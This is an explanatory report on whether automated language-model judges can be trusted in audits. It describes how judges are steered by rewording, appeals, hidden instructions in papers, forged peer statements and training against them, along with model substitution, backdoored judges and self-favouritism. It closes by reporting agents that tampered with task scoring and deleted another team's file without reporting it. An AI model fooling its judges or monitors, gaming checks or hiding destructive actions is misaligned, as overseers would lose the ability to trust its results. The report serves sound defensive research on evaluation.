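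Gorbett and colleagues offer a partial check for shared errors that needs no labels. The organiser gives two judges a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is larger than 72" and "61 is smaller than 72", in separate questions. If both judges accept both statements, they must share an error. In the paper's tests, after a correction for the models' tendency to say yes, this caught between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in the models' answers, depending on the dataset. Passing the check doesn't show that a panel is reliable, because two judges who accept the false statement and reject the true one look the same as two who are right.

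The test items also have to resemble the real ones. Zhou and Lin's panel seemed safe when it accepted only 1.3% of false claims that were self-contradictory, but it accepted 42.9% of those that contained wrong numbers. They recommend repeating the test regularly, and an organiser should also repeat it whenever a judge model changes. Even a recent test only covers flaws that occur at their usual rate, and a developer who looks for items that fool every judge can make such items much more common.

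## Can the audited party steer an automated judge?

A developer under audit writes most of what an automated judge reads, including the answer, the reasoning behind it and any supporting documents. If a certain wording makes the judge approve flawed work, the developer can use it without tampering with the judge or paying its operator. The judge then votes as a malicious auditor would, even though its operator is honest. TRUST sets the malicious share of language models to zero, so it doesn't account for this case.

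### How steering a judge differs from bribing a person

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) considers it misconduct to hide instructions in a paper so that a language model will review it favourably. ICML's *Publication Ethics* compares this to bribing a reviewer. The intent is the same, but steering a model is cheaper and easier to repeat.

A bribe to a human auditor has to outweigh what the auditor could lose, such as a deposit or a licence, and the developer usually has to pay again for the next verdict. The auditor may also refuse and report the offer. A developer who wants to steer a language model can practise without anyone else seeing the failed attempts. If the audit uses a model with public weights, the developer can practise on an identical copy.

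Suppose the judge wrongly approves 2% of flawed items, and each rewording of an item has an independent 2% chance of approval. The chance that at least one of 150 rewordings is approved is then 1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰, or about 95%. At TRUST's highest price for a language-model check, $0.10, 150 checks cost $15. In practice the chances won't be independent, so some flaws will take far more attempts and others fewer. Either way, the 2% error rate no longer applies to an item that the developer has reworded until it passed.

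Far fewer attempts can be enough to mislead an automated judge. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had a small model write 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems and pick the one it judged best. The judge's pass rate exceeded the share that passed the real tests by 20 percentage points with one program per problem, and by 59 points with 16 to choose from. The share that passed the tests rose only from 27% to 29%.

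A wording that sways an automated judge once will probably sway it again. In *Stability vs. Manipulability*, Dutta and Moharir (2026) had two judge models compare the same 100 pairs of answers twice, and only 2 of the 200 verdicts changed. The wording should also work on every seat that runs the same model. If four of five seats run it, one successful wording would supply the four votes that TRUST's quorum requires, whereas a briber would have to win over four people.

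### Arguing with a judge after the verdict

The same two judges were much less steady when somebody argued with them. A neutral request to reconsider changed none of the 200 verdicts, but messages arguing for the other answer reversed 49%. Messages claiming that experts disagreed with the verdict reversed 74%.

In a second experiment, Dutta and Moharir chose which answer to argue for regardless of the judge's first verdict. Only 19.4% of verdicts changed, and the judges chose the favoured answer no more often than after a neutral request. The messages seem to destabilise the verdicts more than they steer them towards a particular answer. This is only mildly reassuring for an audit, because a developer appeals only against fails, which is closer to the first experiment.

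In that experiment, the challenges reversed 54% of the verdicts that disagreed with human preferences and 45% of those that agreed. If these rates also hold for pass-or-fail verdicts, consider a developer who appeals every fail from the judge in the calibration examples, which has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. In a batch of 50 sound and 50 flawed items, the appeals would change about 3 sound items and about 16 flawed ones from fail to pass, lowering the specificity to 0.39.

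Disagreement between the two judges is a better sign of a weak verdict than their stated confidence, which doesn't help because it was at least 70 out of 100 every time. Where the judges had disagreed at first, 75% of verdicts reversed, compared with 43% where they had agreed. Both judges are older models from one family (GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini), so the rates may be quite different for current models.

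The organiser can easily fix this problem by ending the conversation once the judge has voted and sending any appeal to a person, or to a new judge that sees the item without the developer's argument.

### Labels that change the verdict

A judge's choice can also depend on information unrelated to quality. Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, asked six models to pick the better text in each of 100 pairs of factual explanations and 100 pairs of stories. They attached invented labels, for example that a human wrote one story and a language model the other, and then swapped the labels.

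On the stories, swapping the labels "new" and "old" shifted Claude 3 Haiku's choices by 71 percentage points and GPT-4o's by 16. Swapping "human" and "language model" shifted Gemma 3's choices by 45 points and GPT-4o's by 16, in favour of the supposed human. Gender labels had little effect on any model. These are net shifts. Reversals in opposite directions cancel out, so the number of changed verdicts may be higher.

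The judges also had to explain each choice. The date and source labels never appeared in the explanations from GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku. On the factual questions, the date appeared in 46% of Gemma 3's explanations and 57% of Qwen3's, but their choices still shifted by 37 and 32 points respectively. An organiser who looks for steering by reading the explanations would therefore miss most of it.

A date can be a fair reason to doubt a factual answer, but it is hardly a reason to doubt a story. Marioriyad and colleagues also added the labels to the judge's prompt, so the experiment doesn't show that a developer could get the same effect by putting that information in the judged text. Organisers can easily strip out separate labels before the judge sees an item, but claims about authorship or date within the text are harder to remove.

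### Forged statements from other judges

Some panels let judges read one another's opinions before voting, which gives an attacker another way to influence the vote. *Forged Peer Judgments Mislead Multimodal LLM Judge Panels* (Shu, 2026) tested seven models from seven companies on questions about images. Before its final vote, each judge read a false statement attributed to another panel member.

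The forgeries overturned 35% of correct verdicts on one dataset and 33% on another. The rate ranged from 17% to 48% across the seven judges. Genuine mistakes by other judges overturned 24% and 13%, although the second figure comes from only 38 cases. The forged statements were more concise than the genuine ones, so the difference may come from style. When Shu first refined the forgeries on a separate stand-in judge, they did 1.28 times as much damage.

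The attacker in this experiment could alter the field in which the panel's software quotes other judges. An attacker can't do that through ordinary text in a judged answer, so the attack would need a break-in or a dishonest supplier. TRUST's auditors vote before they can see one another's votes, which rules out this attack.

For panels that do share opinions, Shu compared each quoted statement with the majority of the other judges' earlier blind votes and discarded the statement if the two disagreed. This blocked 84.9% of the forgeries but only 4.9% of genuine correct statements. The check relies on the majority being right, so it would fail on an item that fools most of the panel.

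### Hidden instructions in papers under review

The best-documented attempts to steer automated judges outside a laboratory come from academic publishing. Nikkei Asia's *'Positive review only'* (2025) reported 17 research papers containing hidden instructions that told AI tools to review them favourably. The lead authors came from 14 institutions in eight countries. Most of the papers were in computer science, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Some Researchers Are Hiding Secret Messages in Their Papers*. The count covers the attempts the reporters found, whether or not they worked.

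A hidden instruction can influence a human review even where language models are banned, because some reviewers secretly consult one anyway. ICML forbade its 2025 reviewers to write reviews with language models. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026) cites a randomised comparison at the 2026 conference in which 22.5% of reviewers under a ban reported using a model.

Conferences have responded with rules and traps. ICML found a handful of hidden instructions among its accepted papers in 2025 and reported the authors to its board, but didn't withdraw the papers because the conference was about a week away. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) notes that another large conference, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), now classes hidden instructions as research misconduct. Authors who break ICLR's rules on language models risk having their papers rejected without review.

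In 2026, ICML's organisers used the same technique to catch reviewers who had broken an agreement not to use language models. They hid an instruction in every submitted paper that told a language model to include two particular phrases in its review. They chose the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so a reviewer was very unlikely to use both by chance. The organisers caught 795 reviews this way and rejected 497 papers submitted by offending reviewers (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026, *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*).

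In the organisers' tests, most leading models followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time. This shows that text inside a document could still direct leading models in early 2026. However, the models only had to add two harmless phrases, a much smaller change than reversing a verdict, so the result isn't an estimate of how often a developer could obtain a false pass.

The trap can also mislead human reviewers. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that when the NeurIPS conference set a similar trap, a reviewer initially rejected a paper because he thought its authors had planted the instruction.

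### What steering does to a calibrated estimate

Without steering, the judge from the calibration examples passes 60% of a batch in which half the items are sound, and the correction formula recovers the true rate of 0.50. Suppose the developer learns which flaws the judge tends to miss and uses this to lower its specificity from 0.7 to 0.5, while its sensitivity stays at 0.9. The judge then passes 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 70% of the batch, and the old correction gives (0.70 + 0.7 − 1)/0.6 = 0.67, although the true rate is still 0.50.

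Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, derive a general formula for this error. If θ is the true share of sound items, a correction with outdated error rates is too high by

[θ × (new sensitivity − old sensitivity) + (1 − θ) × (old specificity − new specificity)] / (old sensitivity + old specificity − 1).

In the example, this is 0.5 × 0.2/0.6, or 0.17. Steering helps the worst systems most because of the factor 1 − θ. The same drop in specificity adds 0.03 to the score of a system whose outputs are 90% sound, but 0.33 to the score of one whose outputs are all flawed. Steering can also reverse a ranking, since a rival that does not steer the judge and has a true score of 0.60 would rank below the steered system, which scores 0.67.

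Collecting more data of the same kind makes matters worse, because the interval narrows around the wrong value.

| Items judged | Calibration items of each kind | Reported share of sound items | Chance that the interval contains the true 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.67 ± 0.30 | About 80% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.67 ± 0.09 | About 7% |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.67 ± 0.03 | Almost zero |

*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) points out that when comparing two versions of a system, grading more tasks reduces the random error but not the distortion from a judge that treats the versions differently.

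The certification test by Feng and colleagues is vulnerable too. In the earlier example, a system passed if the judge marked fewer than 11.9% of its outputs as failures. A system that fails 20% of the time, twice the limit, could pass if its developer cut the share of failures the judge catches from 70% to 19%.

Rerunning the judge on the old calibration items wouldn't reveal any of this. *Who Drifted* (2026) uses fixed items with trusted labels to distinguish a change in the judge from a change in the audited system, which works if the operator has updated the judge. But steering changes only the developer's outputs, so the judge still scores 0.9 and 0.7 on the old items.

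A judge's error rates also differ between systems when nobody is trying to steer it. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had a judge grade two models' answers to biology questions. The judge's sensitivity and specificity added up to 1.09 for one model, barely better than guessing, and to 1.38 for the other. Applying one model's calibration to both produced a corrected comparison that favoured the wrong model, with a confidence interval that excluded a tie.

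Ameur and colleagues simulated four AI agents whose work differed in ways that affected the judge's accuracy. Even when the judge's average error rates were known exactly, using the same correction for all four agents produced 95% intervals that contained the true score only 1.6% of the time. The corrected scores never ranked all four agents correctly in 250 runs.

Reusing a calibration sometimes works, however. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) calibrated a judge on one system and applied the result to four others. The calibration carried over well to three of them. They had made the fourth deliberately unhelpful, and its estimated score was 0.31 too high. Calibration may therefore be safe to reuse among ordinary, similar systems but fail for the kind an audit most needs to catch.

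### Training against a judge

Developers often train their systems by rewarding outputs that an automated judge prefers. This can teach a system to exploit the judge's mistakes even if the developer only wants better answers.

Zhou tested this on school maths problems with a small model, Qwen3-4B. The model wrote several answers to each problem, judged them without seeing the correct answer, and learned to favour the kind it had approved. The answers contained little written reasoning, which kept accuracy low and left many errors for training to exploit. After two rounds, the judge's pass rate rose from 72% to 94%, while true accuracy stayed at about 20%. The share of wrong answers the judge accepted rose from 65% to 91%.

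Calibrating this judge before the training would have given a sensitivity of about 0.96 and a specificity of 0.35. At that point, the correction would have turned the 72% pass rate into the true accuracy of 21%. After the training, the same correction would give an accuracy estimate of about 92%.

Judges not used in the training also accepted more of the wrong answers. The share rose from 48% to 57% for a Llama model, from 76% to 92% for a Gemma model, and from 44% to 55% for a panel of three model families that had to be unanimous. When Zhou used such a panel as the training reward, the share it accepted rose from 41% to 73%, and the share accepted by a larger model outside the panel rose from 56% to 85%. Training against one judge can thus create the common-cause failures that a mixed panel should prevent.

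The judge's pass rate can exceed the true accuracy by at most the share of wrong answers, so the damage depends on how often the system is wrong. When the model could reason at length and got 84% right, the gap after training was only 9 percentage points. With a Gemma model as both writer and judge, the effect appeared in only three of five training runs.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found that a model can learn to fool judges much stronger than the one it trains against. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model against a small judge that reasons before it scores. The model learned to produce deceptive outputs that also earned high scores from a much larger judge. On a public creative-writing benchmark scored by another judge, GPT-4.1, it beat the comparison model about 90% of the time. Two other models trained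 the same way did less well on the benchmark.

The small judge had looked reliable beforehand, scoring 86 out of 100 for agreement with the larger one. Good agreement on ordinary outputs is therefore weak evidence that a judge will be reliable on outputs from a system that has trained against it or a similar judge.

Human judges can be steered too. Wen and colleagues showed in 2025 that training on human ratings can teach language models to mislead their raters. Writers also adapt to automated readers. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* warns that authors may start to write for a model's score, and cites evidence that companies revise their disclosures once they know machines read them.

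### Which assumption each remedy restores

Calibration assumes that the judge's measured error rates carry over to the audited items. Collecting new human labels on a random sample of the audited system's own outputs restores that assumption. In the running example, a sample of 200 outputs would include about 100 flawed ones, and the judge would have passed about half of those. The new estimate of specificity would be 0.50 ± 0.10, which rules out the old value of 0.7.

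In the simulation by Ameur and colleagues, random human checks raised the share of intervals that contained the true score from 1.6% to about 94–95%. Landesberg and Narayan suggest taking a small sample for each new system. If the sample shows that the old calibration is inaccurate, the organiser recalibrates or declines to report a score.

Like election officials, an organiser who checks the results after every new label also needs a method that accounts for repeated checks. In simulated audits, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true value at every check in only 53.5% of runs, compared with 99.5% for intervals designed for repeated checks.

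The drawback is that every audited system now needs its own labels, which removes much of the saving from using a judge. By the formula from Dorner and colleagues, 200 human labels combined with this judge are worth at most 320 human labels alone, and steering lowers that maximum to 247. Steering therefore increases the number of labels the audit needs but no longer makes the audit wrong, provided that the same text doesn't mislead the people who supply the labels. Like any random re-check, this one would probably still miss a single dangerous item among thousands.

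Keeping the judge secret, or changing it often, is meant to restore the assumption that the developer has to act before knowing who will vote. Suppose an organiser draws five judges at random from ten models, and approval needs four votes. A text that fools six of the ten models gets approved in 26% of draws, and one that fools eight gets approved in 78%. If the developer can resubmit the item for up to five fresh draws, the text that fools only six also has a 78% chance of approval.

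Secrecy therefore works only if a text that fools one model usually fails on others, and Zhou's results suggest that such a text often fools other models too. Secrets also leak. Agarwal and colleagues say their trap is easy to avoid once people know of it, and it was public for almost the whole review period. Still, keeping the judge's exact model and prompt private takes little effort and makes it harder for the audited party to rehearse.

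A third approach is to separate instructions from content, so that the judge assesses everything the developer writes and never follows it as a command. Current models do this unreliably. The larger judge in the study by Liu and colleagues was trained to resist misplaced instructions, and the researchers added specific warnings to its prompt, but it still failed to recognise the deceptive outputs. Even perfect separation wouldn't stop a convincing wrong answer from misleading the judge, because such an answer contains no instruction.

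Zhou had much more success by making the judge answer the question itself before using the developer's answer. The judge then accepted 1.2% of wrong answers, compared with 72% when the prompt only told it to recompute the answer. Making the judge answer first restores the assumption that its mistakes don't depend on what the developer wrote. But the judge has to be able to solve the problem. On the coding problems, the method helped larger judges and made the smallest one slightly worse. It also suits questions with one definite answer better than essays or safety judgements.

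Programs offer the strongest protection where they apply, because persuasive wording doesn't affect the result of a sum or a software test. When Zhou rewarded answers for matching the correct one instead of for getting the judge's approval, the judge's pass rate no longer diverged from the true accuracy. This supports TRUST's assumption that persuasion doesn't affect program seats, but only for the property that the program checks.

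## Can an automated judge itself be the malicious party?

TRUST sets the malicious share of machine seats to zero, originally on the ground that their work is verifiable. Even if no developer steers a judge, that zero depends on the claims that the operator ran the stated model on the stated input, that the model was sound when the operator received it, and that the model doesn't favour some verdicts for reasons unrelated to the item. Verification in the usual sense addresses only the first claim.

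### Whether the operator ran the stated model

An operator who earns a fixed fee per verdict saves money by running a cheaper model than the one advertised. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) looked for this at three unofficial services that resell access to well-known models. Of the 24 model endpoints they tested, 11 failed a check that identifies a model from its answers to chosen questions. On a set of medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84% through Google's service and about 37% through each reseller.

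The researchers caution that a failed test doesn't establish intent. Resellers that hide their sources are also probably worse than the average provider. But TRUST lets anyone with a deposit and the right hardware run a seat, so its operators may be more like these resellers than like Google.

A substitute model is fairly easy to spot from its text if it differs a lot from the original. In earlier work that Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) discuss in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, trained classifiers recognised which model had written a text about 98% of the time. Cai and colleagues tried to tell models from *quantised* copies, which store the same weights less precisely to save memory, but their classifiers were right only about half the time, no better than chance.

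Another method compares the overall pattern of outputs with that of a trusted copy. It worked better on large models, until the operator mixed honest answers with substituted ones. When 20% of the answers came from the quantised copy, the test raised an alarm about 5% of the time, the same as its false alarm rate.

TokenRhythm Technologies' *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a newer test for such mixtures. An honest operator's settings tend to shift all the answers slightly, while a substitute model adds a few answers that are very unlikely under the advertised model. The company reports that its test detects low rates of substitution with few queries. But these tests depend on a pattern across many answers, so an operator who ran the advertised model on 999 items and wrote the thousandth verdict by hand would probably pass.

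### Why rerunning the judge isn't enough

An organiser could instead run the model again on the same item and compare the results, but a mismatch wouldn't prove fraud, because a language model can give different answers to the same input even with all deliberate randomness turned off. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions slightly affects the result, and that order depends on the hardware and on what else the server is processing. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which 1,000 identical runs of one model produced 80 different outputs. When Cai and colleagues compared commercial services with their own copies of two models on 100 questions, the outputs never matched exactly.

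Karvonen and colleagues reduce the problem by fixing the randomness. A language model picks each token (a word or part of a word) partly at random, using numbers generated from a *seed*. If the organiser sets the seed, more than 98% of tokens match on a rerun. Where a token differs, the rerun shows how strongly the model preferred another one, and a strong preference is suspicious. After 300 tokens, this method distinguishes a heavily quantised copy from the original almost perfectly.

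The operator does no extra computation, and the organiser's check takes less computing time than the original run, because a model can process finished text about three to five times as fast as it writes. However, the organiser needs a copy of the weights, which rules out most leading commercial judges unless their developers do the checking.

An operator can also send a compressed record of the model's internal activity with the text, which makes two tokens enough to detect the quantised copy. But the record only shows that the activity matches the text, so a dishonest operator could write "pass", run the correct model over that word, and send a matching record.

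### Peers, sealed hardware and cryptographic proofs

A network of independent operators can compare them with one another. Yuan, Campoy and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, but Verify*, asked three models 20 factual questions, 25 times each, and converted every answer into a point in a space of 1,536 dimensions. The average distance between two models' answers was 32 to 65 times the spread of a single model's answers. That ratio flatters the method, because the distance adds up the differences over all the dimensions, while the spread is an average per dimension. Measured the same way, the models were only about 0.8 to 1.7 spreads apart, so identifying a model from one answer may be much harder than the published ratio suggests. (Some of the researchers work for the network that would use the method.)

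Peer comparison also assumes that most operators are honest. If most have switched to the same cheap model, the comparison flags the honest ones. It also needs several operators to run the same model, whereas TRUST recommends a mix of models.

*Trusted hardware* doesn't depend on other operators. Some processors can run a model in a sealed area and sign a statement of which software and weights are loaded there. Cai and colleagues measured slowdowns of 3% to 16%, depending on server load and whether they measured delay or total output. The organiser has to trust the chip's manufacturer. Yuan and colleagues note that the signed statement doesn't prove that the server used the sealed model to answer a particular request.

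A *zero-knowledge proof* certifies that an operator carried out a specified calculation, without revealing private data such as the weights. Producing the proof takes far more computation than checking it. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that one existing system took 388 seconds to prove a run of a 7-billion-parameter model and 2.4 seconds to check the proof. If a suitable processor rents for $2 an hour, the proof costs about $0.22, more than twice TRUST's highest price for a language-model check. Proofs cost far more for judges that reason at length before voting. Karvonen and colleagues cite an estimate of about 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model.

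The lighter method in *Towards Verifiable AI* takes milliseconds, but it replaces the cryptographic guarantee with an assumption that different models have distinguishable internal values. Other designs prove only part of the calculation. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), aimed at commercial services, covers a sample of the operations. In *NanoZK*, Wang (2026) lets an auditor check selected layers of a model but concedes that the full guarantee requires checking every layer. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (November 2026), producing the proofs is still the bottleneck.

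### What a valid proof leaves unproved

Even if every verdict comes with a valid proof, the proof may only show that some set of hidden weights produces the output, and those weights need not belong to a serious model (*Hollow-LLM Attack*, 2026). The organiser can prevent this by accepting only proofs tied to weights that the supplier fixed in advance, as in *FlashProve-Next*.

The proof also covers only the input that the operator committed to. An operator could add a sentence to the judge's instructions and prove, correctly, that the model ran on the altered text. The organiser therefore has to check that the committed input consists of the agreed instructions and the whole item.

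An operator who chooses the seed can also rerun the judge until it approves a flawed item. If the judge approves the item in 5% of runs, independently each time, an operator who tries 59 seeds has a 95% chance of getting at least one approval with a valid proof. In practice the chance is probably lower, since only 2 of 200 verdicts changed when Dutta and Moharir repeated their comparisons. The organiser can prevent this by choosing the seed.

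Even with the right weights, input and seed, the proof doesn't show that the verdict is correct.

### Judges altered in training

If somebody tampered with a judge before the operator received it, a proof of execution shows only that the altered model ran. An attacker with access to the training data can train a judge to approve items that contain a hidden trigger and to behave normally otherwise. Tong and colleagues reported in 2025 that altering 1% of a judge's training data roughly tripled the scores it gave to the attacker's model.

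Such changes can be hard to find or remove. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write unsafe code only when the prompt stated a certain year, and standard safety training didn't reliably remove the behaviour. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest trainer can plant a trigger that no efficient test of the model's outputs will detect. Researchers built all of these changes deliberately, so these cases can't be used to estimate how many judges in use are altered.

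A single alteration can affect several seats on a committee. If five honest operators all run the same altered model, an item with the trigger gets five approvals. Buying models from different suppliers therefore has a clearer benefit here than it had against honest errors. With a quorum of four, the attacker would have to alter the models in at least four seats, unless the suppliers all trained on the same tampered data.

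### Telling a judge what its verdict will do

A judge that is unaltered and honestly run may still respond to something other than the item it is judging. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) tested whether a judge's verdicts change when it is told how they will affect the judged model. They had three judge models label the same 1,520 responses, ranging from clearly safe to openly harmful, as safe or unsafe under four sets of instructions. In one set they gave no context. In the others they told the judges that low scores would lead to retraining, that low scores would lead to permanent shutdown, or that high scores would lead to release to millions of users.

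The table shows how often the judges flagged subtly harmful responses to prompts from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests.

| Judge | No context | Retraining | Shutdown | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 38.7% | 32.7% | 33.3% | 34.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 33.1% | 26.0% | 30.8% | 23.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38.7% | 32.7% | 33.3% | 31.3% |

The paper's headline result, the drop from 33.1% to 23.3%, occurred when the judge read that high scores would lead to release, although the abstract mentions it alongside the threats of retraining and shutdown.

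Most of the shifts were smaller. Across the two safety benchmarks, 46 of 72 comparisons moved towards leniency, 10 stayed the same and 16 moved towards strictness. Average shifts per judge and condition were 0.3 to 2.6 percentage points in the detailed results, but 2.2 to 3.5 in the paper's summary. Some of this leniency was an improvement, because the judges stopped flagging some safe responses.

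It is also doubtful that the judges were reacting to what would happen to the judged model. The prospect of the model's release should make a careful judge stricter, but it had much the same effect as the threats. A neutral sentence of similar length might also have shifted the verdicts, but Gupta and colleagues didn't test one.

They describe the bias as invisible in the judge's reasoning. They searched the reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 wrote before 4,560 verdicts for a list of telltale words and found none. But the list includes "consequence" and "production", which are likely to appear at least occasionally in thousands of discussions of harmful text, so the search may have failed. *The Silent Judge*, by Mari Oriyad, Rohban and Soleymani, and the earlier experiments with swapped labels better support the general finding that judges' reasoning omits what sways their verdicts.

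An organiser can largely avoid the problem by leaving the stakes out of the instructions and using the same instructions for calibration and the audit. If an operator mentioned the stakes only during the audit, the correction would be inaccurate. For the judge in the calibration examples, a 9.8-point drop in specificity would raise the corrected score of a batch in which half the items are sound from 50% to 58%.

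### Judges that favour their own and related models

Identical instructions don't help if the error rate depends on who wrote the item. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight recent models from four developers answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers without seeing who wrote them. On average, a model placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other seven models placed that same answer, and all eight models favoured their own. (About 0.15 of the 1.22 comes from the rivals, since a judge that moves its own answer up pushes the others down.)

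Hiding the authors' names is therefore not enough to prevent favouritism. Showing the names weakened it slightly, by 0.09 positions. In simulated consultations with patients, the preference was about half as large, at 0.53 to 0.62 positions.

Judges also favour models from their own family. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) studied four families of older open models, with no judge grading its own outputs. When they compared each judge's support for its own family with its support for the others, Qwen seemed to have a bias of 16 percentage points and Yi almost none. These figures mostly reflected the quality of the answers, and TRUST's self-favouring scores have the same flaw. When they instead compared how different judges treated the same family's answers, Qwen and Yi both had a bias of 7.6 points, and the other two families had 3.4 and 8.4. Changing the mix of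 judges changed 18.5% of the outcomes compared with a panel balanced across families.

Familiarity may explain much of this. Text from a judge's own family was about twice as predictable to it per token, and controlling for predictability reduced the measured effect by 61%. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) removed writing style by having ten models each pick sets of 20 story elements from a fixed list and then score the sets. The preference disappeared once the researchers controlled for the quality of the sets and the strictness of the judges, and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores.

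However, labels could restore the preference. Calling a set "your own selection" rather than another language model's raised its average score by about 0.4 on a seven-point scale, whether or not the label was true. This seems to conflict with the slightly weaker preference that Ansari and colleagues found when they showed names. Perhaps a model doesn't treat its product name as referring to itself, or the names' reputations affect its judgment.

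Some apparent favouritism is good judgement. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used questions with known answers and found that strong models often preferred their own answers because those answers were better. Harmful preference arose mainly on questions the judge had answered badly. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) checked whether judges that fail a question also vote for other models' answers to it. After they corrected for this, only 51% of the examples from earlier studies remained statistically significant, but these accounted for about 90% of the total preference.

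A judge can favour its own work without recognising the work as its own. For example, a model that has learned the wrong dose of a drug may write that dose in an answer and later approve it as a judge.

### Whether a preference counts as malice

A judge with such a preference most resembles the captured auditors in Gujarat, whose reports depended on who had hired them. It isn't malicious by the definitions used so far, because it isn't voting to make the audit wrong, but it also doesn't have the fixed error rate of a noisy auditor.

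For bounding error rates, whether a judge is called malicious matters less than the pattern of its errors. Suppose a judge approves 5% of flawed items from four outside developers and 25% of flawed items from its own maker. A calibration set drawn equally from all five developers would give an average of 9%. If five such judges erred independently at that rate, and an item needed four approvals to pass, a flawed item would pass with probability 0.0003. When the judges audit their own maker, the probability is 0.016, about 50 times higher.

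The calculation is the same whatever causes the 25% rate. The judge may find the style familiar, or it may share its maker's false beliefs. A bribed operator could produce the same rate with an unbiased judge by changing about 21% of its correct fail verdicts to passes for that developer. In each case, the bound fails because it uses one error rate for everybody, while the real rate depends on the author. It also fails if the rate depends on the stakes.

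As with a steered judge, the organiser can measure this dependence by labelling a sample of the audited developer's outputs, without knowing what causes it. Removing judges related to the audited system also helps, but leaves fewer models to choose from.

Intent still affects how far the organiser can trust that measurement, because a bribed operator or a model that can detect tests can behave well until calibration ends.

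Indirect evidence suggests that an organiser can't assume good conduct from language models in general. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of tests by the security company Gray Swan, reports how often 20 models cheated when working as agents on ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), the rates in December 2026 ranged from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Cheating included tampering with the software that scored the task. In one case, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a file another team was still using and didn't report it.

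These agents had many more opportunities to cheat than a judge that only answers "pass" or "fail", so their rates can't be used to estimate the malicious share ρ. But the highest rate is almost 80 times the lowest, which makes it hard to justify using one figure for all language models, especially zero.
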